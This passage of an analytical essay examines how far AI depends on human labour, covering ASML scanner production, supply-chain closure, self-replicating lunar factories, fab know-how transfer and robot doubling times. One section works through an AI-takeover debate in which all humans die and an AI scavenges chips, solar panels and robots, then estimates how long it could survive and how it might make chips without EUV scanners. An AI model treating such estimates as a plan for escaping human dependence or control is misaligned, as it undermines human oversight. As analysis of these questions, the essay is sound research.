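ASML makes some of the other critical modules in San Diego, in Wilton, Connecticut, and in Taiwan. An ASML employee told WIoT Group that the company's cleanrooms run around the clock, with people working in shifts. Final assembly is in Veldhoven, the Netherlands, where engineers join the modules, test them together and write the software that coordinates them.

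ASML then takes the scanner partly apart, because it is too big to ship whole. An EUV scanner fills about 40 containers, which travel by cargo plane. Engineers rebuild it in the customer's fab, align it and test it again. To save time, ASML now leaves some final testing until the machine reaches the customer. The Samsung engineer who doubts that robots would speed up chip production estimates that assembly takes four to five months, or seven to nine including installation.

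### Sixty-five machines a year

Demand for chips has pushed ASML to build scanners faster. In its July results, ASML (2026) said it would ship about 65 standard EUV scanners this year and add 30% to its capacity in 2027. It was also considering a further 30% increase for 2028.

| Year | Standard EUV scanners |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 44 shipped |
| 2026 | about 65 expected |
| 2027 | capacity for about 85 |
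| 2028 | capacity for about 110, if ASML goes ahead |

Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030* gives a figure of 48 machines for 2025, apparently because it includes High-NA models. By October ASML had concluded that even 110 machines would be too few for 2028. It has started building a large new site in Eindhoven, but the first phase won't be finished until 2029, according to CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026).

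Much of the increase could come from spending less time on each machine. The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that a scanner spent about 22 weeks in ASML's cleanrooms a few quarters ago, and that the company is trying to cut this to 15 or 16. Cutting the time from 22 weeks to 15.5 would let the same cleanrooms produce 42% more machines a year, which is more than the whole increase planned for 2027. This year's 65 machines may already reflect some of that gain.

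ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said the company could shorten its tests without lowering quality. It is also converting cleanroom space from research to production and helping suppliers remove bottlenecks. The Samsung engineer argues that there's a limit to how much AI can speed up the assembly and testing of such precise equipment. ASML's plan is compatible with that, but it suggests the company could cut the time by almost a third. These changes let ASML produce more with the same kind of workforce, but don't reduce its dependence on people.

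ASML's plan falls well short of the 200 scanners a year that would make the engineer reconsider, but each new scanner will print more wafers. A model due in early 2027 handles up to 260 an hour, compared with 230 now, so 110 of them could print about 1.9 times as many wafers as 65 of today's. ASML has also demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source, which uses faster tin droplets and could eventually raise output by about half, according to IO+'s *ASML’s major chipmaking breakthrough boosts output 50%* (2026).

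Zeiss could still hold this back. ASML tells its investors that Zeiss's capacity limits how many scanners ASML can produce, and it had lent Zeiss €1.91 billion by the end of 2025. Wiley Industry News (2026) reports that Zeiss is adding about 25,000 square metres at Oberkochen for production and related work. Tom's Hardware points out that more floor space doesn't make a mirror quicker to polish. It does let Zeiss polish more mirrors at once, if it can find the people and the measuring machines. *Zeiss dismisses bottleneck concerns* (van Gerven, 2026) notes that Zeiss has been a bottleneck before, but an executive says the company can meet demand this time and expand further if necessary.

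### Why small numbers favour people

Some of the work of building a scanner is close to craft. Zeiss says decisions about its optics often still need its specialists' experience. Its apprentices learn to polish lenses and mirrors by hand before they use modern machines. In ASML's *Inside the insanely clean, precise world of high-tech manufacturing*, the head of the San Diego factory describes the aptitude needed to look at a drawing and know intuitively which technicians and engineers could build the product.

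ASML has little reason to automate such work to save on wages. It sold 17 EUV scanners in the third quarter of 2026 for €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each. Fifty people working full-time on one machine for 22 weeks, at €60 an hour, would cost about €2.6 million, or 1% of the price. A robot station for one step might serve only 65 machines before the design changed.

Low production volumes also make it hard to show that a robot is good enough. To demonstrate a 99.9% success rate with 95% confidence, a robot has to succeed about 3,000 times in a row. If a step happens once per scanner, that would take 46 years at the present rate of production. The tablet robots at Longcheer made 3,000 attempts in about a day. Even if a robot learned the step very quickly, its owner would have little evidence that it could safely handle a mirror that had taken months to make.

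This applies less to operations that are repeated often. A scanner has tens of thousands of parts, so a robot could tighten bolts, fit seals and connect hoses many times on each scanner, and practise on scrap in between. ASML wants its standard and High-NA scanners to share a common design by early next decade, which would increase the repetition. The hardest work to automate is likely to be rare adjustments that affect the whole machine, such as finding out why two good modules don't work together. AI may well become good at diagnosing these problems before robots can fix them.

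General-purpose robots would also weaken the argument about wages, because one robot could do a hundred rare jobs and spread its cost over all of them. Cotra gives this answer to the problem of the long tail of odd jobs, and scanner assembly would be a demanding test of it. Meanwhile, ASML has a strong reason to use robots wherever they would let it finish a machine sooner, because an extra scanner is worth much more than the labour that goes into it.

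### Closure

Even if robots learned to assemble scanners, they would still need the parts. ASML buys about 80% of its materials and components from other companies. It has around 900 suppliers for its products, compared with the 600 that DHL's *Focus on the details* gave for 2016. Many of these suppliers are the only source of what they make. They also buy machine tools, pumps, motors and chips, and some of the chips come from fabs that use ASML's scanners.

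Engineers who study self-copying factories use the term closure for the share of a production system's parts and materials that the system can make itself. A system with 100% closure needs only raw materials and energy from outside. ASML alone has about 20% closure, while the world economy as a whole has 100% because it has no outside suppliers. Self-sufficient AI would need 100% closure without human labour, though it could leave out most of what the present economy makes.

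A closure figure can mislead, because it depends on whether people count by weight, by value or by number of parts. A GB300 rack weighs about two tons, but the silicon in its 72 processors weighs only about 200 grams, assuming each processor has two dies of eight square centimetres and the wafers are the usual thickness. A factory that could make everything in the rack except that silicon would have 99.99% closure by weight, but its racks couldn't compute without imported silicon.

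### Factories on the Moon

The best-known studies of closure are about space, where every imported kilogram needs a rocket. In the summer of 1980, a group convened by NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education designed a lunar factory that could copy itself, and published the design in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982). The first factory, or "seed", would weigh about 100 tonnes and take about a year to make a copy.

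Robots would melt the lunar soil to pave a site and dig up more soil for a chemical plant. The plant would separate the soil into useful elements, mainly with hydrofluoric acid. Other robots would make plaster moulds and cast parts from metal or molten rock. Mobile assembly machines would put the parts together under a canopy of solar cells. The designers included a plant for making chips but considered it more speculative than the rest. They suggested it might be more practical to send chips from Earth as "vitamins", meaning parts that the factory needs in small amounts and can't easily make.

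Robert Freitas, who co-edited the NASA report, and Ralph Merkle later surveyed the field in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). They point out that a machine can copy itself and still depend heavily on its surroundings. A robot that snaps together six ready-made modules to form another robot has replicated, but somebody else made the modules. Their design for a molecular assembler, which nobody has built, would make its mechanical parts from simple molecules in a surrounding liquid. An outside computer would send it instructions as pressure waves, so it would need no onboard computer and would not have to make electronics to copy itself.

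Philip Metzger and three NASA colleagues proposed closing the supply chain gradually in *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2013). Their lunar industry would start with crude machines operated remotely by people on Earth, and use them to make better ones. At first it would import whole machines, then only boxes of electronics, and later only chips. It would make its own lithography machines in the second-to-last stage and its own chips in the last. In their model, landing 12 tonnes of equipment over about 20 years produces an industry of 156 tonnes, with 60 humanoid robots. Landing 41 tonnes in total could produce as much as 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots.

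These results come from a simple model, and the paper calls for further analysis. Nobody has built even a small version of the factory. Still, all three designs either import their electronics or put off making them for as long as possible.

Chips are light and cheap to ship but take an enormous amount of equipment to make. Adding that equipment to a factory can increase the amount it has to import. Suppose a 100-tonne factory makes all of its own parts except 4 tonnes of electronics, so its closure is 96%. It then adds a 50-tonne chip plant to make those electronics, but can't make 10% of the plant's own parts. Each copy now weighs 150 tonnes and needs 5 tonnes of imports instead of 4, even though closure has risen to almost 97%.

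A single chip plant could serve hundreds of factories, as fabs do now, so closure is easier to reach for a large industry than for a small seed. An Earth-based system would also have air, water, every element and a huge stock of existing machines. But the lunar designs use chips only to control machinery, while a population of AI systems would need them to run on. An industry that can't make chips therefore hasn't solved the main problem.

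### When imports run short

The 96% factory shows how a small gap in closure can eventually limit growth. Each copy needs 4 tonnes of imports. Ten doublings turn one factory into 1,024, so the 1,023 new copies need about 4,100 tonnes of imports, half of it for the last doubling. The factories make more than 98,000 tonnes of equipment themselves, but they couldn't finish any of the copies without the imports.

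Now suppose that each factory can copy itself once a year but imports are limited to 40 tonnes a year, enough for ten copies. The number of factories doubles every year for four years, from one to 16. The next doubling would need 64 tonnes of imports, so from then on the industry adds only ten factories a year. Ten years after the start, it has 76 factories instead of 1,024. In general, if *I* is the yearly limit on imports, *M* the weight of a factory and *c* its closure, the industry can add at most *I* / ((1 − *c*)*M*) factories a year.

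Raising closure to 99% would cut the imports needed for each copy to one tonne, and there would be 224 factories after ten years. But growth would still become linear once the industry reached the import limit. Factories also wear out, so if each lasts 20 years and imports allow ten new ones a year, there can never be more than 200.

EUV scanners could have the same role as the imports. If robots did everything in the chip supply chain except build these scanners, the number of leading-edge fabs could grow only as fast as people at ASML and Zeiss supplied them. If those people disappeared, the fabs could keep using their existing scanners, but the number of fabs would eventually fall.

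### Living off salvage

AIs that lost their human suppliers might not need a complete supply chain right away. In an online debate about AI takeover, one participant imagined that everyone dies on the same day, leaving a human-level AI on a single chip with a solar panel and two remotely operated robots. The robots collect more chips and panels, each set running another copy of the AI, and build more robots from scavenged parts. Solar panels can last 30 years, and homes and data centres contain hundreds of millions of graphics processors. The AI could therefore have decades to rebuild a chip industry.

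An opponent in the debate replied that power stations need constant maintenance and that the grid would fail within days, long before the AI could make anything. After learning that the panels in the example weren't connected to the grid, the opponent conceded that such an AI could rebuild supply chains, though painfully and slowly.

Power looks manageable on a small scale. A Blackwell rack draws over 100 kilowatts, or roughly 1.5 kilowatts per processor. A rooftop panel averages perhaps 70 watts over day and night, so each processor would need about 20 panels, plus batteries. The example's assumptions about the AI are more optimistic, since today's most capable models run on many processors at once.

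Processors would probably last long enough. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, faults in the GPUs or their memory interrupted training about 200 times in 54 days. If every such fault had destroyed a GPU, about 8% would have failed each year. At that rate, 1.9 million of ten million processors would still work after 20 years, and 800,000 after 30. Many of those faults may have needed only a restart, and an AI that couldn't replace its chips would run them cooler and more gently than Meta did. However, the power supplies, pumps and storage drives around them would need repairs.

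Working robots would run out sooner than chips. Suppose 1,000 robots each last two years, and the parts from two worn-out robots are enough to make one that works. Their number then halves every two years, and only one is left after 20. Salvaging the millions of robot arms in the world's factories would delay this, but the robots would eventually have to make new bearings, gears and motors. These are much easier to make than chips, because salvaged machine tools can cut the metal parts and salvaged electronics can control the tools. The reply that salvaged equipment would fail first is therefore probably right about robots and wrong about chips. The AI would have decades to start making chips but perhaps only a few years to start making robot parts.

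ASML's records suggest that lithography machines could also last, since about 95% of the systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. But those systems have had spare parts and skilled care throughout, from a support staff that now numbers around 10,000. An EUV scanner left in a fab without power or clean air would be very hard to restart.

The participant who proposed salvage would avoid EUV scanners. Electron beams can draw equally fine patterns with much simpler machines, and an AI with no need to make a profit could fill square kilometres of warehouses with millions of them. Matching present output would be difficult, though, because each beam is so slow. Suppose a beam carries 10 billionths of an ampere, the resist needs 100 millionths of a coulomb per square centimetre, and the pattern covers half the wafer. One layer of a 300-millimetre wafer then takes about 41 days.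 An EUV scanner prints 220 wafers an hour, so matching it would take more than 200,000 beams.

But survivors of a collapse would need far fewer chips. If a processor had 20 such layers, 1,000 beams could pattern about 450 wafers a year. With 60 large chips per wafer, half of them working, that would yield roughly 13,000 processors a year, enough to maintain a stock of 160,000 if 8% failed annually. The AI would still need pure silicon, resist, etching machines and everything else in the fab, but by this estimate a small AI population could do without the most difficult machine in today's supply chain.

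The blogger dnhkng gives a much less favourable estimate in *The Silicon Leash*, arguing that even a superintelligent AI would depend on the human-run chip supply chain for at least 10 to 20 years. A company that makes resist for chip makers may also sell chemicals to car makers and medical companies, the blogger argues, and it may close rather than shrink if those customers disappear. By the blogger's figures, a new supplier of chip-grade chemicals takes two or three years to qualify, and a plant for processing rare earths takes seven to ten years to build.

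Those delays matter a lot to an AI trying to get the next generation of chips from an economy that still runs on money, but less to one that can keep using old chips and run a chemical plant at a loss. The blog post supports its figure of 10 to 20 years with argument alone. If salvage works, AI could become self-sufficient well before robots had taken over the normal economy, provided the robots could already repair and build one another. Lee doubts that they will be able to do that any time soon, so salvage doesn't resolve his disagreement with Cotra, though it does reduce the number of things robots would have to be able to do at the start.

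### Counting the people

Cotra guesses that AI now depends on tens of millions of people, but her guess isn't based on a detailed count. In her debate with Lee, she asked for a map of the whole supply chain, showing how many workers, machines and power plants it takes to sustain millions of AI systems. She wanted to know how many people could "drop dead today without affecting the AIs", and to track that number over time.

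A rough calculation from spending gives a similar answer to Cotra's. Suppose the world spends $600 billion a year on AI chips, data centres and their power supply. All of that money eventually becomes wages or profits somewhere in the supply chain. The average worker worldwide produces about $30,000 a year, so $600 billion corresponds to the work of 20 million people. Chip companies produce far more per worker and make large profits, so the true figure is probably lower. At $150,000 per worker, it would be four million. For comparison, Deloitte estimated that just over two million people worked directly in the chip industry in 2021.

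This kind of count includes workers in proportion to how much of their labour goes into AI, so it doesn't show how many people AI depends on. If a power station sends a tenth of its output to data centres, the count includes a tenth of its staff, but the data centres would still need nearly all of them.

How many people are essential also depends on how long the AI has to last. ASML and Zeiss illustrate this.

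| Group | Number of people | If they all disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| ASML's customer support | about 10,000 | Scanners in fabs would start to go unrepaired, though chip makers do some of the work themselves |
| Zeiss's production staff for chip-making optics in Oberkochen | more than 2,700 | ASML would run out of optics for new scanners, but existing ones would keep working |
| ASML's research and development | more than 16,000 | Development would stop, but the factories could keep building current models for some time |

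The Zeiss figure is a few years old, and the company has grown since. An AI that has to survive for only a month may depend less on any of these groups than on the people who run the electricity grid. But one that has to last 50 years would depend heavily on the 2,700 people in Oberkochen, unless it can make do with coarser chips or electron beams. A useful count of the people AI needs would therefore give separate numbers for several periods, perhaps a month, a year, ten years and indefinitely, and AI is not self-sufficient until the last number reaches zero.

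### Trials for robots that build machines

ASML could start by recording how many hours people spend on each step of building a single scanner, and which steps robots have never attempted. Its 900 suppliers could do the same for their parts. The total would be out of date within a few years, but a second count would show whether the hours were falling and which jobs weren't changing.

Refurbishing lithography machines would be a good test of robots. ASML already takes back older machines, upgrades them and resells them, and it sold eight in the third quarter of 2026. Robots could take one apart, replace the worn parts, realign the optics and put it through the same acceptance test as any other machine, without anyone touching it or controlling the robots remotely. An old machine costs much less than an EUV scanner, so a mistake would be affordable. If robots could do this for ten different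 models, the argument that low-volume work needs people would be much weaker. If they could do everything except the final alignment, people would still be essential, but perhaps only hundreds of them.

A sealed site could test whether robots can close the supply chain and how long they can rely on salvage. Its owner would stock it with solar panels, a few hundred processors, machine tools, a large heap of discarded electronics and 100 robots, then lock the doors for five years. Cameras would record how many robots and processors still worked each month, and which missing part stopped each of the others. A steady fall in the number of working robots would support the view that salvaged equipment fails first. If the number held steady after the original motors and bearings had worn out, the robots would have closed the part of the chain they need soonest. The list of missing parts would then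 show what they had to learn to make next.

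## Whether factory know-how can pass from people to machines

Robots that could make every part of a chip factory would still have to know how to run it. In his debate with Cotra, Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, and asked how long the rest of humanity would take to restart the factories. He thought it could well take decades. He said thousands of people in Taiwan know very specific things, such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a certain problem. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which workers have but nobody has written down.

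Cotra replied that companies will already have trained AI on what those workers know, because automating their jobs is profitable, or that AI will be able to relearn the work from textbooks and experiments. Lee accepted that some AI might by then have the information the others needed, but he wasn't sure how much of it.

A fab's software stores the settings for every step, so Lee's survivors would inherit recipes that had worked the day before. They wouldn't know what to change when a part wore out or a new batch of chemicals behaved differently. They might make some chips fairly soon, but with a poor yield they couldn't explain.

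In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that developing a new process, building the capacity and ramping up production now takes five to seven years, with "no shortcuts". The survivors would lack the experience of TSMC's engineers, but they would already have the machines and a finished recipe, whereas TSMC's engineers start without the recipe. If inexperience made everything take three times as long, even starting from scratch would take 15 to 21 years. Lee's "decades" is therefore possible, but only if inexperience slows the work greatly or the stored recipes turn out to be of little use.

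### Moving a process to Arizona

TSMC's first fab in Phoenix, Arizona, shows what it takes to pass on this knowledge when the experts are still around. TSMC set out to copy its 5-nanometre fab in Tainan. According to *Why is TSMC Building a Fab in the American Desert?* (Chang, 2022), engineers wrote out procedures for production and maintenance, charted the production flow in exhaustive detail, and translated material into English.

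TSMC expected its American engineers to train for 12 to 18 months before they started work in Arizona, rather than relying on documents alone. *Taiwanese Transplants Moving to Phoenix in Droves* (Jensen, 2023) reports that more than 600 American hires had completed months of training in Taiwan by March 2023.

That July, TSMC said production would probably slip from late 2024 to 2025 because it couldn't find enough skilled workers (Fortune, 2023). It lacked people who could install equipment to the standard a fab needs (Shilov, 2023, *TSMC Delays Arizona Fab Deployment to 2025, Citing Shortage of Skilled Workers*). TSMC sent hundreds of people from Taiwan to help, more than 500 according to a report cited by Quartz. Installing equipment takes both hands and know-how, so this episode doesn't settle whether fabs are shorter of workers or of expertise, a question Cotra and Lee also discussed.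 TSMC was also in a dispute with construction unions, which it settled late that year (Fortune, 2024).

The delay was short. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said the fab had entered high-volume production in the fourth quarter of 2024, close to the original date. The second fab has been delayed longer, from 2026 to the second half of 2027.

Early yields in Arizona were surprisingly good. The head of TSMC's American division said the share of usable chips was about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan (Taipei Times, 2024). *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, S. Lee and Koch, 2025) gives two reasons for caution. Taiwan had already been running the process in volume for more than two years, so TSMC had worked out the settings before moving them to Arizona. Most of Arizona's early chips were also small, around one square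 centimetre, while Tainan was making NVIDIA processors of nearly eight square centimetres.

Larger chips are more likely to contain a defect, so a four-point lead means little unless TSMC compared chips of similar size. Wei's statement in January 2026 that Arizona's yield and defect density are "almost equal to Taiwan" is better evidence, because defect density doesn't depend on chip size.

TSMC has done much better in Arizona than with its first American fab, WaferTech, which it founded in 1996. According to Patel and colleagues, WaferTech took four years to reach normal operation, and its profit margin on identical products stayed 20 to 25% below Taiwan's. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges* (2026) reports that TSMC told a Taiwanese official the first Arizona fab's trial run had gone more smoothly than it expected.

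But the Arizona site still needed many people to train its staff. In May 2025 it had 3,000 employees, just under half of them Taiwanese, mostly on temporary assignments to train new staff, according to Axios' *Inside TSMC's cultural shift in Arizona* (2025). TrendForce cites a report that more than 1,000 Taiwanese engineers went on three-year postings, which are now ending. Those postings add up to about 3,000 years of experienced engineers' time, though the engineers presumably spent much of it running the fab rather than teaching.

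Some of the necessary knowledge was also held outside TSMC. The company runs its own gas systems in Taiwan but depends on a supplier, Linde, in Arizona. Patel and colleagues report that an outage at Linde's plant sent impure gas into the fab and ruined wafers worth millions of dollars.

The Arizona factory shows that people can pass on an advanced process within a few years if they work alongside their successors. This supports Cotra's idea of training AI while the experts are still working. It is much weaker evidence that AI could relearn the process without them, because workers in Arizona could ask colleagues in Taiwan whenever something went wrong.

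### Copying what nobody fully understands

Intel found a way to move a process to another factory without first learning why it works. In the 1980s, yield fell predictably each time Intel transferred a new technology to a factory, then recovered, a pattern engineers called the "Intel U" after the shape of the graph. Chris McDonald, who had helped start up several Intel factories, described the solution, "Copy Exactly", in Intel (1998).

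Engineers had traditionally made improvements when they moved a chipmaking process to a new factory, such as buying a newer machine or adjusting a recipe. As chips became more complicated, these changes caused unforeseen problems. In one generation of chips, a reliability fault delayed a new factory's opening by three months, and matching the original factory's yield took about a year. Details that had once seemed trivial, such as air pressure and the temperature of the rinse water, now affected the results, and in one case the length of a cooling hose had a catastrophic effect.

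Intel therefore told its engineers to copy everything that might affect the process, down to the number of bends in a pipe, unless copying was impossible or a change had an overwhelming advantage. They then compared the two factories at four levels:

1. what goes into each machine, such as gas flow, temperature and power
2. what comes out of each step, such as the thickness of a film
3. how simple test circuits perform
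4. how the finished chips perform

If two results didn't match, engineers had to find the cause. They weren't allowed to compensate by adjusting something else, because that might change a property they weren't measuring.

McDonald reports that two new factories matched the original line's yield from the start. When a subtle fault appeared in the metal wiring, engineers had so few differences to check that they traced it within a week to a typing error in a recipe. He thought the search would have taken many weeks under the old approach.

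Copying could still take a lot of work. In Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 65 nm yields already at 90 nm level*, a manager at an Intel fab in Arizona said his team had spent weeks recreating the air quality of the company's Oregon site, because a difference in humidity can change yield substantially.

In China Daily (2006), one analyst said there was no scientific evidence that the method gave Intel an advantage, while another defended copying even the make and colour of the paint. McDonald's evidence is a comparison of Intel's factories before and after the change, but Intel was making many other changes at the time. The historian Christophe Lécuyer writes that it also adopted Japanese equipment and operating procedures, and had caught up with Japanese chip makers by the early 1990s. The method probably helped, but nobody can say how much of the improvement came from copying details such as the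 pipes.

Copy Exactly is a third possibility for AI, besides Cotra's two. An AI system wouldn't need to know why a hose has to be a certain length if it could measure the hose and order another like it. Lee's survivors would be even better placed than Intel's second factory, because they would have the original machines.

However, the method needs identical supplies and a factory that already works well to compare against. Self-sufficient AI would eventually have to make its own hoses, pumps and chemicals, any of which might differ from the originals in ways nobody had thought to record. McDonald also warned against using the method to develop new processes, which need experimentation. Copying could keep existing fabs going for some time, but an AI that had to replace their suppliers would need to understand much more.

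### Engineers against algorithms

Lam Research tested how well software could do one part of a process engineer's job, tuning an etching step. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) describes the test, which was set up as a game. Players could change 11 settings, including pressure, power and gas flows, to etch a deep, narrow hole of the right shape in a film of silicon dioxide. A simulator returned six measurements and a picture of the hole.

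Players tried to reach the target as cheaply as possible. Each recipe cost them $1,000, plus $1,000 for every batch, roughly what such experiments cost on real wafers. A recipe chosen at random had a 0.003% chance of meeting the target.

The six professional players all had PhDs. Three had more than seven years' experience and three had less than one. They competed against three algorithms that used Bayesian optimisation, a method that uses the results so far to choose the next recipe. The algorithms started with no knowledge of etching, and each made 100 attempts.

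| Who chose the recipes | Cost of reaching the target |
|---|---|
| The best engineer | $105,000 |
| Algorithms alone | Less than $105,000 in only 13 of 300 attempts |
| One algorithm that was allowed to keep going | $739,000 |
| The best engineer, then the best algorithm | $52,000 (median) |

Engineers made rapid progress early on but struggled to get all six measurements right at once. The algorithms were better at this fine-tuning. They had too little guidance if they took over too early, but if they took over too late, the engineer had already run up costs on less useful experiments.

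The rules made the start especially hard for the algorithms. Each one began with 32 random recipes, which cost at least $33,000. It then tried one recipe at a time, at $2,000 each, so it could try only about 36 more before spending as much as the best engineer. The engineer also narrowed the range of settings to search, which raised the chance that a random recipe would work from 0.003% to 0.27%. Much of the engineer's contribution was therefore knowing which settings to rule out, and a person might be able to write that kind of knowledge down.

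In the same study, senior engineers made the same progress as junior ones for about half the cost. According to a later conference talk listed by the Materials Research Society (MRS, 2024), the game can also compare the value of experience with that of education. If losing every experienced engineer only doubled the cost of tuning each step, a restart would be expensive but wouldn't take decades. But the game covers only one step. It leaves out machine drift and the interactions between hundreds of steps, where experience probably matters most.

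Kanarik and colleagues expected human expertise to remain essential for the foreseeable future, but thought that giving algorithms more knowledge of the field would let them take over earlier. Today's AI models have been trained on a great deal of text about plasma etching, so the failure of algorithms that lacked that knowledge is a poor guide to how well these models would do.

Knowledge can also pass from machines to people. In *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films*, an algorithm ran real experiments to find the best way to grow films of gallium oxide, a semiconductor. The researchers then extracted a simple rule from its results. A person who varied one setting at a time needed 58 runs to make a film almost as good as the algorithm's best, then used the rule to decide which settings to refine. There were only four settings,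 which helps explain how the person came so close.

### AI in working factories

Chip makers now use AI for many parts of this work. NVIDIA says TSMC uses NVIDIA software to control processes, analyze yield, run its fabs and spot rare defects. *Virtualization as a New Scaling Law for Semiconductor Devices Beyond Geometric Scaling*, a review, lists systems that act as "virtual" engineers in design and simulation. One combines the language model GPT-4 with conventional machine learning to work out the properties of transistors and guide their design.

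The effect on output is still small. In TSMC's January 2026 call, Wei said AI had raised productivity in its fabs by 1 or 2%. Since 1% of TSMC's 2025 revenue was $1.2 billion, even that gives the company a strong reason to teach AI more of what its engineers know. But we would expect a gain of that size from a tool that helps experts rather than one that replaces them.

Electronics manufacturers have gone further in using AI agents to manage information. Foxconn is building a system called MoMClaw, which connects sensors and machine signals to hundreds of specialised agents. A plant manager can ask it in ordinary language what has gone wrong, and it suggests a plan. According to NVIDIA, Foxconn projects that MoMClaw will improve the time taken to find the cause of a fault by 80%, raise labour productivity by 15% and reduce machine failures by 10%.

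These are forecasts, and even if they prove right, people would still do most of the work. A 15% rise in labour productivity lets a factory make the same amount with 13% fewer people. Faults also still need repair, however quickly they are diagnosed. If a fault takes two hours to diagnose and two to fix, cutting diagnosis time by 80% shortens the stoppage from four hours to 2.4.

Wistron is building similar agents to find the causes of faults on its circuit-board lines. Inspection has produced more definite results. Cooler Master, which makes cooling equipment, trained an inspection system partly on computer-generated pictures of defects. NVIDIA says the system catches 99.6% of defects and misses 78% fewer than the earlier method, which implies that the earlier method caught about 98.2%. Artificial pictures can partly make up for the shortage of data on rare faults, but only faults that somebody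 already knows how to draw, so they can't teach a system about an unknown interaction between two steps.

### Knowledge spread across many companies

To train AI on what workers know, companies would need records of it, and no company has them all. A chip maker knows how its wafers turned out, while an equipment maker knows how its machines behave in many fabs. Rivals have little reason to share this information with each other. Cliff Hou, a TSMC executive quoted by Patel and colleagues, attributes the company's success partly to having everything it needs within an hour's reach in Taiwan. This suggests that engineers from several firms often solve problems together, and each firm may record only its own part.

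For the most advanced chips, transferring know-how to machines is easier than it sounds. Taiwan has over 90% of the world's capacity for making these chips, most of it TSMC's, so one company could supply much of the data on how to make them. Firms can also train AI without giving away their secrets. For example, NVIDIA's design for factory agents uses open models and can run on a computer beside the manager's desk. The know-how would then be spread across many private systems, each trained on one company's work. If people disappeared, those systems might be able to combine their know-how, provided they could connect to one another and enough suppliers had trained one.

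Small suppliers are a bigger worry because, as Collier pointed out, they have less reason to automate. A firm that makes one kind of valve may never find it worthwhile to record how its best technician works, so Cotra's argument that companies will train AI for profit is weakest for these suppliers.

Missing information is a bigger obstacle than handwriting, which software can read from a scanned notebook. A technician may log that they replaced a seal without noting which sound or smell made them suspect it. Failed experiments may not be recorded at all, although they show which approaches don't work. Cameras and sensors could capture more of this from now on, and Foxconn's system for checking assembly work already captures people's movements. AI could also interview engineers about their decisions, though people can't always explain what they do.

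An AI that lacked these records would have to experiment, and some faults take months to show up in finished chips. It could save time by testing ideas in simulation and choosing its experiments well. Engineers might also have to let it run experiments without interfering. Kanarik and colleagues observed that their algorithms changed many settings at once without explanation and chose some experiments that looked wasteful. They warned that engineers would be tempted to step in, which could raise costs.

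### Testing the vanished workers

Lam could start by running its game again with current AI models. Each simulation takes less than ten minutes on a 16-core computer, so 100 attempts of 100 recipes each would take 70 such computers about a day. One group of models should get only textbooks and published papers, and another should also get records of how Lam's engineers had tuned similar steps. The difference between their scores would show how much those records help. Lam could then have the better group tune the same step on real wafers.

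An old fab could provide a much tougher test. Wei said in January that TSMC was reducing its capacity on six-inch and eight-inch wafers, so it may have production lines to spare. The company could shut down three similar lines, send the experienced staff away, and bring in people who were good with their hands but had never worked in a fab. On the first line, the newcomers would have only manuals and textbooks. On the second, they would follow an AI system that had read the same material. On the third, the AI system would also have trained on the line's records and on interviews with its former staff. Nobody could phone an expert, and TSMC would introduce some faults that weren't in the records.

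The experiment would measure how long each line took to regain its old yield and whether it could hold that yield for a year, including after a change of chemical supplier. If newcomers with textbooks managed this within two years, Lee's "decades" would look far too long, at least for older chips. If only the AI with the records succeeded, companies would have to record what workers know before they retire or lose their jobs to automation. If the AI with only textbooks did as well, missing records would be a much smaller obstacle, even at the firm that makes the valves.

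## How fast robots could multiply once they build robots

Even if AI learned to run every factory in the supply chain, it would still need enough robots and factories to do the work. How soon it could have them depends on the doubling time, which is how long a stock of robots and factories takes to double. Forethought estimated this in two ways, in the same research note as its figures for people working under AI direction, and got about a year both times. It assumed that AI is abundant and that robots can already do every physical job, so the estimates describe how fast production could grow after full automation and don't help predict when full automation will happen.

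### What factories add in a year

A factory that cost $1 billion and adds $1 billion of value a year could in principle pay for a copy of itself in one year. If it adds only $500 million a year, it needs two. Forethought applied this reasoning to the whole of American manufacturing:

payback time = capital / value added per year = $5.4 trillion / $2.6 trillion ≈ 2 years

Value added is what manufacturers have left from their sales after paying other companies for materials and services.

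Forethought's summary table has the fraction upside down, which would give about six months, and so does the formula for its second estimate. The table also gives both sums in billions of dollars instead of trillions. Neither mistake affects the result, because the calculation itself uses the right fraction and the units cancel. Official figures for 2022 support the result. Value added was $2,668 billion, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product*, a table from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Fixed assets were worth $5,464 billion, according to CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which draws on the same government agency. Dividing fixed assets by value added gives 2.05 years.

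American manufacturing grows far more slowly than the calculated speed. Its value added rose by less than 3% a year from 2022 to 2025, even before subtracting inflation. According to Forethought, this is because only a small part of today's capital makes more capital, and because factories need people to run them. The capital stock could double at the calculated speed only if nearly all output went into building more capital.

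Forethought then adjusted the two-year figure. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which Forethought considers a small factor. It considers labour a larger one, at very roughly half the cost of new capital. Manufacturing wages were $1,024 billion in 2022, according to FRED's *Wages and salaries*, or 38% of value added. This excludes benefits and the labour that goes into materials, so "roughly half" is plausible. If manufacturers had to pay those wages before buying anything else, the payback time would be 3.3 years. Forethought thinks that working day and night would more than make up for this, but chip fabs would gain nothing because they already do so.

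The last adjustment is for better management by AI, which Forethought thinks could make growth two to four times faster. This brings the estimate down to a year or less. It is the least certain step, because Forethought based it on differences between average and excellent human workers and firms. TSMC has so far reported a gain of 1 or 2% from AI in its fabs. More capable AI should do better, but a doubling would be a large improvement for a fab that already runs close to its limits.

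### What one robot earns

The second estimate starts with a manual worker in the United States, who earns about $40,000 a year. A robot running around the clock would work three times as many hours, and Forethought assumes that good AI would make it twice as productive per hour. The robot would then do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

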